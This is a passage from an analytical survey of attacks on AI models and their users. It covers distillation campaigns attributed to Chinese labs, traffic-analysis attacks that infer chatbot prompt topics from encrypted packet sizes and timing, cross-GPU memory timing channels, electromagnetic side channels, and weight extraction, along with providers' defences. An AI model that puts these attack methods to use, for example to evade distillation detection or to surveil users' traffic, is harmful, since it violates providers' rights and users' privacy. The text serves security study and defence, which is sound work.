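Anthropic can count the requests it receives, so the large totals are the best-supported part of its account. Linking the requests to a company takes more inference. Anthropic says it used internet addresses, details attached to the requests and information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. This would be strong evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it.

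Shared accounts make it harder to attribute requests to a particular company. Companies often reach Claude through resellers that run thousands of accounts, and Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An error in dividing this traffic among the companies would change each company's total but not the overall volume.

The government's advisory contains at least one mistake or unclear entry. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, after the original R1 came out in January. DeepSeek used the same names for later versions, so the agencies may have meant those, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were still released after the period the advisory gives.

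Requests to Claude also don't prove that a company trained on the replies. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's replies to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic may have seen more of this process than a provider normally would, because it says that Alibaba also used Claude to build its training infrastructure and that SenseTime, another Chinese company, used Claude to write a distillation pipeline.

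It is hard to tell how much the student models gained. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring large improvements with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but its public reports give no figures for that research. Kratsios wrote that the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the exchanges, as Banaei and colleagues did with individual documents, and only the accused companies could do this for their own models.

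Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It competes with these companies, and in February it argued that their reliance on distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. This is a reason to want independent evidence for the claim that distillation explains much of the Chinese companies' progress, though not to dismiss Anthropic's counts.

Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax could start asking the new model questions right away, whereas an attacker using a profiled attack would have needed to check whether the template still worked on the new target, and perhaps to build another.

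### Limits on access

A provider can limit how many requests each customer makes, but large campaigns spread their requests over many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February averaged fewer than 700 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could exceed. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A daily limit would have had more effect on that campaign, although Alibaba could have used more accounts.

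Providers therefore look for connections between accounts. Thousands of similar requests on one narrow subject are suspicious even if each looks harmless. Anthropic blocks traffic it attributes to distillation and asks some customers to verify their identity. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful for training. However, a customer who is wrongly suspected then gets worse answers without knowing why.

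In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. The company measured this in reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working through a problem, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The figure therefore doesn't measure how much the collection of ordinary answers fell. It also covers only activity that Anthropic can detect, so it would leave out distillers who have learned to avoid detection.

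A provider can largely stop the attack on the last layer by withholding log-probabilities and logit bias from everyone, since a chatbot is still useful without them. But it has to supply answers, because customers pay for them. Distillers can get those answers without querying the model themselves. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that people used to reach Claude. These people were real users, so limiting their requests would have restricted ordinary use of the model.

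## Inferring what users ask from traffic and timing

Limiting customers' access to a model protects the model from them, but it doesn't stop someone else from watching a customer's network traffic. Such an attacker tries to infer the customer's prompt or the model's reply, and learns nothing about the weights or the training data. Profiling works well here because the attacker can hold conversations with the same service, record the traffic from each one, and train a classifier on the recordings.

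### What encryption leaves visible

Hosted chatbots encrypt their traffic with TLS, the standard protection for web connections. Someone who runs the Wi-Fi network or works for the internet provider can copy the encrypted packets but can't read them. They can still see how large each packet is and when it arrives. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, point out that this isn't a flaw in TLS. Its usual ciphers produce output as long as the input, plus a constant:

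$$\text{size of encrypted data} = \text{size of original data} + C$$

A language model produces one token at a time, and most services stream the reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. An observer therefore sees a long series of small packets, each with its own size and arrival time. If the reply arrived in one piece, the observer would learn only its total length and how long it took.

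Suppose every packet contains 100 bytes of fixed information and one token, and five consecutive packets are 103, 107, 104, 102 and 107 bytes long. The tokens have 3, 7, 4, 2 and 7 characters, counting the space before a word. "You should see a doctor" fits these lengths, but so does "She bought her a ticket". To choose between them, the attacker has to know what a chatbot is likely to write.

### Token lengths

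Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths back into sentences. They used about 550,000 GPT-4 replies from a public collection, but an attacker could also collect replies as a paying customer. Chatbots are good targets because they often reuse phrases, especially at the start of a reply.

For the first sentence of a reply, the method got the topic right in 54.5% of cases, came very close to the wording in 29%, and reproduced it exactly in 14%. For complete replies, it got the topic right in 38% of cases and the exact text in 0.3%. The paper's summary presents the 54.5% and 29% figures as shares of all replies, although they apply only to first sentences.

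The test for the topic was also lenient, because it accepted any reconstruction that a program scored as similar enough in meaning. One reply said that alcohol can harm the liver, and a reconstruction saying that it can harm sleep counted as a success, although an observer would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the user's health.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all had vulnerable services at the time. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other businesses, responded in March 2024 by adding random padding to each token. In 2025, McDonald and Bar Or could still identify a topic from packet sizes alone on most of the services they tested, although Carlini and Nasr had written in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) that all the services had fixed the problem.

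### Faster replies to easier questions

Carlini and Nasr studied arrival times. Providers speed up large models with methods that save more work on predictable text. In speculative decoding, for example, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. If the large model agrees, several tokens are ready together. Otherwise, it replaces the first wrong token and the process restarts from there. The timing of a reply's tokens therefore depends on how predictable the text is. GPT-4 showed no difference in speed between easy and hard requests in June 2023, but the version of GPT-4 Turbo released in April 2024 answered easy requests twice as fast as hard ones.

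As in other profiled attacks, the attacker first sends the service known prompts many times and fits a statistical model to the delays between packets, then compares a victim's traffic with that model. The simplest test used two prompts, one asking for the numbers from 1 to 50 in order and the other for 50 random numbers. Accuracy in distinguishing them was 94.7% on GPT-3.5. On Claude 3 Opus it was only 60% at first, because the service sometimes put several tokens in one packet, but it rose to 100% once the researchers used packet sizes to work out how many tokens each packet held.

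Choosing between two prompts known in advance is much easier than recognising an unknown one. On the ChatGPT website, the researchers could tell medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time, using a classifier that also took packet sizes into account. They identified a reply's language from ten options 49% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

This timing signal later disappeared from at least one service. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the number of tokens that arrived together to guess which of ten medical topics a conversation was about. They were right 73% of the time for DeepSeek but only 11% for GPT-4o, which is about chance. They couldn't tell whether OpenAI had hidden the pattern deliberately or had changed its software for other reasons.

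### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic from all others. They used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models from major providers. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the encrypted traffic and trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and arrival times. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the classifiers had to recognise questions they hadn't seen.

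A surveillance tool needs high recall, the share of conversations on the topic that it flags, and high precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic. The main score combines precision at every level of recall, and guessing would give about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models. Packet sizes were usually enough, and arrival times alone gave much weaker results.

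These scores come from data in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering, but such conversations are rare on a real network. Suppose an internet provider observes a million unrelated conversations and 100 on the topic, and its classifier flags half of those 100 but also one in every 1,000 unrelated conversations. It flags 50 conversations correctly and 1,000 wrongly. The classifier labels 99.9% of conversations correctly, yet its precision is below 5%. For even half the flagged conversations to be on the topic, the false alarm rate would have to fall to one in 20,000.

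McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this ratio of 10,000 to one. For 17 models, they report 100% precision at a recall of up to 20%. At a recall of 50%, precision stayed at 100% for eight of these models and fell to between 0.2% and 10.5% for the other nine.

The difference between these figures comes from very few errors. A single false alarm in a test on about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the researchers' total, would produce a precision of 10.5%, while no false alarms would give a projection of 100%. Even if a test on all 11,716 produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be about one in 3,900. At that rate, the attack would wrongly flag 256 people in the example and, at a recall of 20%, correctly flag 20. The researchers advise a conservative reading. Microsoft's announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), repeats the caveat but also says that a government could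 reliably identify people who ask about particular subjects, which the data don't establish for a topic this rare.

The choice of questions probably helped the classifiers too. All 100 versions asked much the same thing, and many of the replies would have begun similarly. Probably few of the random Quora questions were about a similar subject, such as tax fraud, which would be harder to tell apart from the target topic. However, a real observer could collect more training data, which improved the results in a separate test, and could wait for the same person to raise the topic several times.

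### Practising on the real service

The attacker can get as many labelled examples as they can pay for by asking the model questions and recording the traffic. Traffic recorded during a question about money laundering, for example, is labelled with that topic. The attacker also practises on the same model and software that the victim uses, which largely avoids the differences between chips that made many templates fail on a second chip.

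Attackers can't use the same method to infer weights. To learn how traffic depends on a weight, an attacker would need recordings of the service running with many known values of that weight, and only the provider can change it. All the attacker's recordings come from one unknown set of weights, so they contain no labels to learn from.

An observer can, however, find out which of several known models is answering. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, identified the right one out of ten open models 95.7% of the time, which was possible because they had recorded all ten beforehand. An attacker can use this result to choose a profile, but not to learn the weights of a model they don't already have.

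Pouryousef and colleagues also trained a classifier to sort prompts into six kinds, including programming, mathematics and summaries. Using only the reply's traffic, it identified the right kind for 67.4% of conversations with prompts it hadn't seen, compared with 16.7% by chance. Using only the size of the request, which shows how long the prompt is, it was right for 51.7%. The models ran on the researchers' own server and there were only 60 different prompts, so these figures may not hold for a busy commercial service.

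A profile of a hosted model can still go out of date. Carlini and Nasr trained their classifiers on one day and repeated the attack for a month. It kept working on two Claude models, gradually got worse on GPT-4 Turbo, and suddenly dropped to chance on GPT-3.5, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. The attacker can fix this by recording new conversations, which is much easier than finding a closer match for a target chip.

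Differences between the attacker's conversations and the victim's are harder to fix. When Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions around the prompts, the accuracy of identifying the model fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. They saw a similar loss with teams of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task together. A classifier could tell which of ten kinds of task a team was doing with 83% accuracy, but with only 52% accuracy if the team was organised differently from those in the training data.

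### Padding, batching and their costs

Providers can hide packet sizes by padding messages with meaningless data before encryption. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to act or didn't reply. OpenAI's fix adds random text of varying length to each streamed message, and Microsoft adopted the same method.

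On Microsoft-hosted GPT-4o-mini, this padding lowered the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. The researchers still consider the remaining risk too small to matter in practice. Their other results give this view some support, since for unprotected models with scores between 90% and 94%, the projected precision was at most 2.3% at a recall of 10%. The comparison is rough, though, because the same type of classifier scored 91.3% on the unprotected GPT-4o-mini in the main test, compared with 97.5% here.

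Random padding still leaks some information because its effect averages out over many packets. If it adds between 0 and 15 characters to each token, a single packet reveals little about the token's length, but an observer with 400 packets can estimate the average token length to within about a quarter of a character. Padding every packet to the same size would prevent this, and sending packets at a fixed rate would also hide the timing. Both use more bandwidth, and a fixed rate delays the text.

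Batching sends several tokens together, so in the earlier example the observer would see one packet with 23 characters of text instead of five separate lengths. The text then appears in jumps, and the user waits longer for each one when batches are larger. In simulations, batches of five tokens removed most of the risk for most models, but GPT-4o-mini's score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models already sent more than four tokens at a time and were still among the most exposed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, and the attack's projected precision against it was below 1%.

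A third option is to mix fake packets with the real ones. This doesn't delay the text, but it doubled or tripled the traffic and gave only partial protection.

Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of offering a language model to users and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves. Many other companies build applications on these providers' models. These applications often forward the model's output to the user one token at a time, which removes any padding or batching the provider applied. In the test with ten medical topics, the researchers identified the topic 73% of the time from GPT-4o's API traffic and 92% of the time from the traffic of a chatbot built on it. The requests all had a similar structure, which made the topics easier to identify than they would be in ordinary conversations.

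Padding is rare in such applications because popular software for building chatbots doesn't support it. Adding it means changing a message format that other programs expect, which can break those programs. Users can partly protect themselves. Microsoft recommends choosing a provider that has fixed the problem, turning off streaming, using a VPN (which encrypts the traffic again and sends it through another server), and not asking sensitive questions on untrusted networks.

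### Two GPUs sharing memory

An attacker who rents part of the same server can detect a language model's activity without seeing the network traffic. Cloud companies often rent the GPUs in one machine to different customers. Each GPU has its own memory, but they share the server's main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that this sharing can reveal one customer's activity to another. The attacker's program repeatedly reads its own data from main memory and times each read. When a language model on the other GPU writes to main memory, the reads take slightly longer. In one experiment, the delay was about 6 nanoseconds on reads that otherwise took 872.

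The slowdown lasts as long as the model is generating text, so its duration indicates the length of the reply. Song and colleagues fitted this relationship on one run of the victim's program and used it to estimate reply lengths in a fresh run. When the researchers set the lengths themselves, the estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means that they put the replies in exactly the same order. The correlation was between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model decided when to stop, up to a fixed limit.

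A rank correlation measures only whether longer estimates go with longer replies. The raw durations would have given the same order without profiling, so the 0.99 correlation doesn't show that the profile predicts the right number of tokens. When the attacker only had to sort replies into short, medium and long, the method usually did no better than a crude measure of how busy the victim was.

The researchers also used the duration to detect when a model had refused a request, since refusals are often short. Knowing this tells the attacker that another customer asked for something the model treated as forbidden. The results varied by model:

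- on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the attack had a balanced accuracy of 95.5%, where guessing gives 50%;
- on a larger Qwen2.5 model, it reached 65% and 82% in two runs and failed in a third;
- on Llama 3.1 8B, it never did better than chance, because the attacker usually couldn't tell where one reply ended and the next began;
- on Mistral 7B, it had nothing to detect, because the model answered most of the forbidden requests at full length.

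Both attacks work only if the two GPUs use the same memory controller, the circuit that manages access to main memory. The victim's model must also be partly stored in main memory and write to it steadily, and the memory has to be busy. The attacker can create the extra load, but someone monitoring the server could notice it. Requests also have to arrive one at a time, at least a couple of seconds apart. Even then, the attack on reply length succeeded on only six of nine fresh runs of the three larger models.

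Song and colleagues also tested vLLM with LMCache, software that companies use to serve models to many users. This setup wrote to main memory in short bursts, and the attacker couldn't tell whether the model was active. The attack is therefore a risk for some installations, not for hosted models in general. Where it works, a cloud company can prevent it by placing customers who don't trust each other on different memory controllers. In one test, this reduced the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. The victim's program can also keep its memory use constant, but the researchers didn't measure how much this would slow it down.

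### Measuring the user's input on a device

When a model runs on a phone or camera, an attacker nearby can try to learn the user's input from the chip's electromagnetic radiation. The user may enter each input only once, so the attacker may not have several traces to average. Liu, van Hoek and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to recognise from a single trace what kind of picture an image network was processing (*Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*, 2025). They didn't need the network's weights, which many earlier attacks on inputs had required.

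On a reprogrammable chip, the classifier correctly identified which of ten handwritten digits was shown in up to 92.8% of pictures, and which of ten kinds of object in up to 89.4%. When the researchers took down the measuring equipment and set it up again, accuracy in one test fell only from 84.4% to 80.0%. They measured the same device both times, so this doesn't show that the profile would work on another person's device.

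On a Raspberry Pi 3, the classifier identified the kind of object 96.3% of the time, which is surprising because the paper gives the image network's own accuracy on these pictures as 72.4%. The radiation may contain information that the network fails to use. Alternatively, the recordings for each kind of object may have differed in some other way, as in the membership tests that accidentally compared documents by date or format. In a control experiment on the reprogrammable chip, the attack failed when the image network was untrained, which is evidence against the second explanation, at least for that device.

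Liu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a small language model on a Raspberry Pi 5, which they slowed down so that their equipment could keep up. Longer replies produced longer traces, and two particular tokens gave measurably different signals. They didn't try to reconstruct a reply. Alhalawani and colleagues later identified single words on the same type of computer. Padding wouldn't stop either attack, because the signal comes from the chip, not the network.

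## What the cases share and where the profiling model fails

The 2002 template attack relied on conditions that ciphers on small devices meet almost automatically. The attacker can buy a second device and choose its key, the key divides into bytes, and decrypting a message shows whether the recovered key is right. The secrets of AI models and their users meet these conditions only in part, and each secret misses different ones:

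| Condition | Template attack on a cipher | Weights and layers on chips | Whole networks, simulated | Membership | Training text | Copying from answers | Traffic and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy whose secret the attacker can set | Yes | Often | Not used | Yes, by training models | No | No | Yes, the service itself |
| Similar leakage on both copies | Sometimes | Seldom tested | Assumed | If the training data match | Only for widely copied text | Not needed | Yes, until the service changes |
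| Repeated observations of a fixed secret | One or a few | Millions | Hundreds of thousands | Many queries, one training run | Yes | Yes | Usually one |
| A secret that splits into small guessable parts | Yes, bytes | Yes | Yes, in sequence | Already a single bit | Yes, tokens | In small networks | Topics, less so wording |
| A way to check the answer | Decrypt a message | Compare answers | Compare answers | Rarely | If another source exists | Compare answers | Rarely |
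| A need for exactness | Yes | For layers, not for weights | No | Yes | Depends on the text | No | No |
| A channel the defender can close without ending the service | Mostly | Mostly, unless the attacker owns the device | Not tested | In part | In part | Only the extras | Mostly |

### Where the conditions fail

Profiling requires labelled examples, and how hard they are to produce depends on what the attacker must do to change the secret. On a chip, the attacker loads a new key or weight. With a hosted chatbot, they type a different prompt. To change whether a record was in the training data, they have to train another model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. At that price, the 128 shadow models that Hayes and colleagues used in most of their attacks would cost about $10 billion, which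 hardly anyone could afford.

The practice copy also has to contain the same components as the target. Horváth and colleagues warn that profiling may fail when a company uses a new type of layer and keeps its design secret, because the attacker can't reproduce that layer on a practice device.

Even with the right components, two copies can leak differently, and whether the attacker can correct for this depends on the cause. Cao and colleagues corrected for differences between chips using unlabelled traces from the target. A membership attacker has no comparable examples for adjusting the profile, because the target model comes from a single training run. Chat traffic is the easiest case, since the attacker practises on the victim's own service.

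Profiling is most useful when the attacker has few measurements of a secret. *BarraCUDA* could use a generic leakage formula instead of profiling because weights stay the same for millions of runs, but a camera's images are never exactly the same twice. Horváth and colleagues trained a classifier on the radiation of a chip that was recognising handwritten digits. It identified the digit 88.6% of the time, although the attacker knew neither the network's weights nor its architecture. Profiling therefore helps most with secrets that belong to users or to people in the training data, and least with the weights, which are the usual target of model theft.

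Keys and networks both divide into small parts, but mistakes are easier to find in a key. A wrong byte soon became obvious in the RC4 attack, whereas rounding often hides a slightly wrong weight. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that going back to correct earlier weights is unlikely to help, because those errors seldom cause later ones. An exception is a kernel recovered with every sign reversed, which makes the weights that depend on it in the next layer match the traces much less well. The researchers used this mismatch to restore the signs in VGG-11.

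A reliable check can make up for a poor profile. Suppose templates from another board leave three candidates for each byte of a 16-byte key. The attacker can try all 43 million combinations and see which one decrypts the message. Someone who copies a model can similarly compare the copy's answers with the original's. But if a membership attack identifies ten people as patients in a medical study, the model's answers don't show which of them took part, so the attacker can't detect mistakes caused by errors in the profile.

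Providers can disguise packet sizes, and device makers can partly shield chips, without changing the model's results. A chatbot provider can withhold extras such as log-probabilities, but it can't withhold the answers, because they are the service.

### Two terabytes of weights

The size of a secret is a poor guide to how hard it is to extract. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights has 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes, as much data as 125 billion AES keys of the shortest length, 128 bits. That size alone doesn't show that measuring the weights is hopeless. Whether a document was in the training data is a single bit, yet Banaei and colleagues detected fewer than 9% of the documents that a model had seen once, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

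Attackers don't have to guess the whole secret at once. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts, but an attacker who can test each of the 16 bytes separately needs only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Horváth and colleagues make the same point about weights. With $N$ candidates for each of $n$ weights, the number of guesses is

$$N \times n \quad\text{instead of}\quad N^n$$

so twice as many weights require about twice as much work. For a trillion weights, that is still an enormous amount. At *BarraCUDA*'s six minutes per weight, one machine would need about 11 million years, and a million machines would need 11 years. If someone found a method a thousand times as fast, the million machines would need about four days. The number of weights makes this attack expensive, but how expensive depends on the method.

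The number of traces needed to copy a model seems to depend more on its depth than on its number of weights. In the simulation by Qaiss and colleagues, VGG-11 had about 18 times as many weights as the small classifier but needed only four times as many traces. ResNet-18 has just 13% more weights than VGG-11 but nearly twice as many layers, and ten times as many traces weren't enough to copy it. Large language models are far deeper (GPT-3 has 96 layers and Google's PaLM has 118), and Qaiss and colleagues think their techniques are unlikely to scale to them.

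Weights also carry less information than their storage format allows, though the saving is modest. For the first layer of a small LLaMA model, *Kraken* counts 5,106 possible values for each 16-bit weight, or about 12.3 bits of information. At that rate, a trillion weights would hold about 1.5 terabytes. Running models in 4-bit numbers, the shortest format *Kraken* describes as typical, would reduce the total to half a terabyte. Common methods of converting weights to shorter numbers also give the attacker a little information in advance. They scale each block so that its largest weight falls at the end of the available range, which means that value must occur somewhere in the block.

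An attacker needs far fewer traces to make an approximate copy of a model than an exact one. In the simulation, 5,000 traces were enough for a working approximate copy of the small classifier, but 150,000 weren't enough for an exact copy.

Horváth and colleagues had been more sceptical about approximate copies in 2024. They added random errors to the weights of trained image classifiers and measured the loss of accuracy. MobileNet's accuracy stayed above 77.8% only if the correlation between the original and altered weights was higher than 0.9994. They put the best accuracy of existing attacks at 99.75% and concluded that these attacks couldn't produce a good copy of MobileNet.

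The two results probably don't conflict. Random errors affect every weight, including the ones the network is most sensitive to. An attack based on correlation tends to make less harmful mistakes, because it usually errs where the wrong weight gives almost the same partial sums as the right one. Tolerance for errors also varies by network. In the 2024 tests, DenseNet-121 tolerated larger errors than MobileNet, even though it has 121 layers and MobileNet has 27. The result for the small classifier therefore doesn't show that every network can be copied this easily, nor does the MobileNet result show that approximate copies are useless.

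### When the attacker can download most of the model

Many companies build their products on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and run them with widely used software. An attacker can install the same model and software on the same type of GPU and change the weights at will. The attacker then has the second copy that this comparison has so far treated as usually unavailable, and with it much of what the owner of a duplicate smart card had.

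Attackers may also have far fewer numbers left to find when the deployed model is adapted from a public one. LoRA, a common method of adapting models, keeps each large matrix of the public model and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices that are 8 numbers wide have 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Someone who obtained these numbers for every adapted matrix could combine them with the public model to reconstruct the complete adapted model.

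Published results support this objection for several secrets other than weights. Pouryousef and colleagues could usually tell from encrypted traffic which open model was answering. Alhalawani and colleagues recognised sensitive words in the radiation of a small computer running a public LLaMA model. Banaei and colleagues found that a public version of a model from before its last stage of training helped them detect documents, but much less than a twin of the model that no outsider would have.

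The evidence on weights is thinner. *Kraken* describes a two-step attack in which the attacker first identifies the public model from its radiation, then extracts the LoRA weights. The researchers assumed the first step had succeeded and tested the second only on three weights of the public model, with seven neighbouring weights already known in each case.

Without those seven neighbours, *Kraken* estimates that the attacker would face up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, or about 18 trillion, for each weight. The researchers think a well-equipped attacker could test that many for the small number of weights in a LoRA adaptation. But the calculation works only if the neighbours' combined contribution stays constant from trace to trace, and the attacker can't ensure this by choosing prompts.

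A busy commercial server would also be harder to attack, because it may process requests from many customers together and the attacker wouldn't know what the others had typed. According to Horváth and colleagues, the existing attacks on weights all require the exact inputs. In one of the tests that linked the radiation to the weights, the GPU processed 128 copies of the same input together.

Shared software doesn't guarantee a usable signal. Song and colleagues couldn't even tell whether a model was active when it ran on vLLM with LMCache. Also, when many companies run the same program, one fix can protect all of them.

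The objection also applies mainly to companies that adapt somebody else's model. *Kraken* notes that the attacker has to recover all the weights if the developer has kept the base model secret. The near-copy is a good reason to expect better attacks on adapted open models, but published experiments haven't yet shown that it makes LoRA weights recoverable. It also helps much less against the secret models that cost the most to train.

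### Copying the file

An attacker who gets into the provider's computers can copy the weights instead of inferring them. Copying two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. The copy is exact, works immediately, and requires no knowledge of how the chip leaks information.

In the 2024 report, RAND lists 38 ways in which attackers might steal weights or help others to do so, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees. The list includes side channels, as well as extraction and distillation from a model's answers. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, whose opinions on side channels varied widely. Many considered it infeasible to leak a complete set of weights through a side channel because the files are so large and the signal carries so little information. Opinions of extraction ranged from "very easy to obviously infeasible".

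RAND adds that a side channel could still expose a key that decrypts the weights or gives access to them. The attacker would then face a problem much like the one in 2002. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment costing $3,000. The attacker would still have to obtain the encrypted file, but a profiled attack on the cipher protecting a model requires far less information than one on the model's arithmetic. Shielding the chips that run the network therefore wouldn't be enough if the hardware holding the keys leaked.

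The file's size also helps defend against direct theft, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than a short message. RAND also recommends interfaces that let staff use the weights without being able to copy them. These measures wouldn't stop someone who recorded radiation from outside the system. But an attacker who could keep a probe beside a data-centre GPU for days might have easier options, because physical access to a computer usually leads to access to its data, according to RAND.

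Direct leaks of model files have already happened. By 2024, RAND had counted one, arguably two, cases in which one of the most capable models of its time became public without authorisation. The news reports it cites concern Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Both companies had already given the files to selected outsiders.

The physical attacks on weights from *CSI NN* to *Kraken* all targeted equipment in the researchers' own laboratories, not a provider's servers. In November 2026, Qaiss and colleagues knew of no attack that had extracted every layer of a realistic trained model, even from a small device. Coqueret and colleagues had copied smaller networks, but they trained the last layer instead of extracting it. A successful attack by an intelligence agency might never become public. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most attacks they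 knew of by well-resourced states had stayed secret. The lack of a published demonstration is therefore better evidence of researchers' capabilities than of governments'.

Later work has concentrated on defending against such governments. In 2025, RAND examined how the US government and AI developers could strengthen the industry's security. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the highest of the five levels defined in the 2024 report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns that level into a first version of a standard for data centres, meant for systems that could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that strictly separate their systems and use data diodes, which let data travel in only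 one direction.

Side channels may threaten a developer's methods more than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) considers secrets such as a new architecture or training technique. Weights can stay on a few protected servers, but a technique is also in documents, on screens and in researchers' heads, and a short conversation may be enough to pass it on. A channel that would take centuries to transmit a model's weights could transmit one of these ideas in minutes. The experts consulted for the paper still worried most about people, including employees who reveal too much at a conference or accept a bribe.

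The fourth and fifth of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' five security levels include shielded rooms, deliberate noise to mask signals, and monitoring for radio leaks. Some of the experts with a background in conventional cybersecurity questioned the expense of these measures, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against a hostile state.
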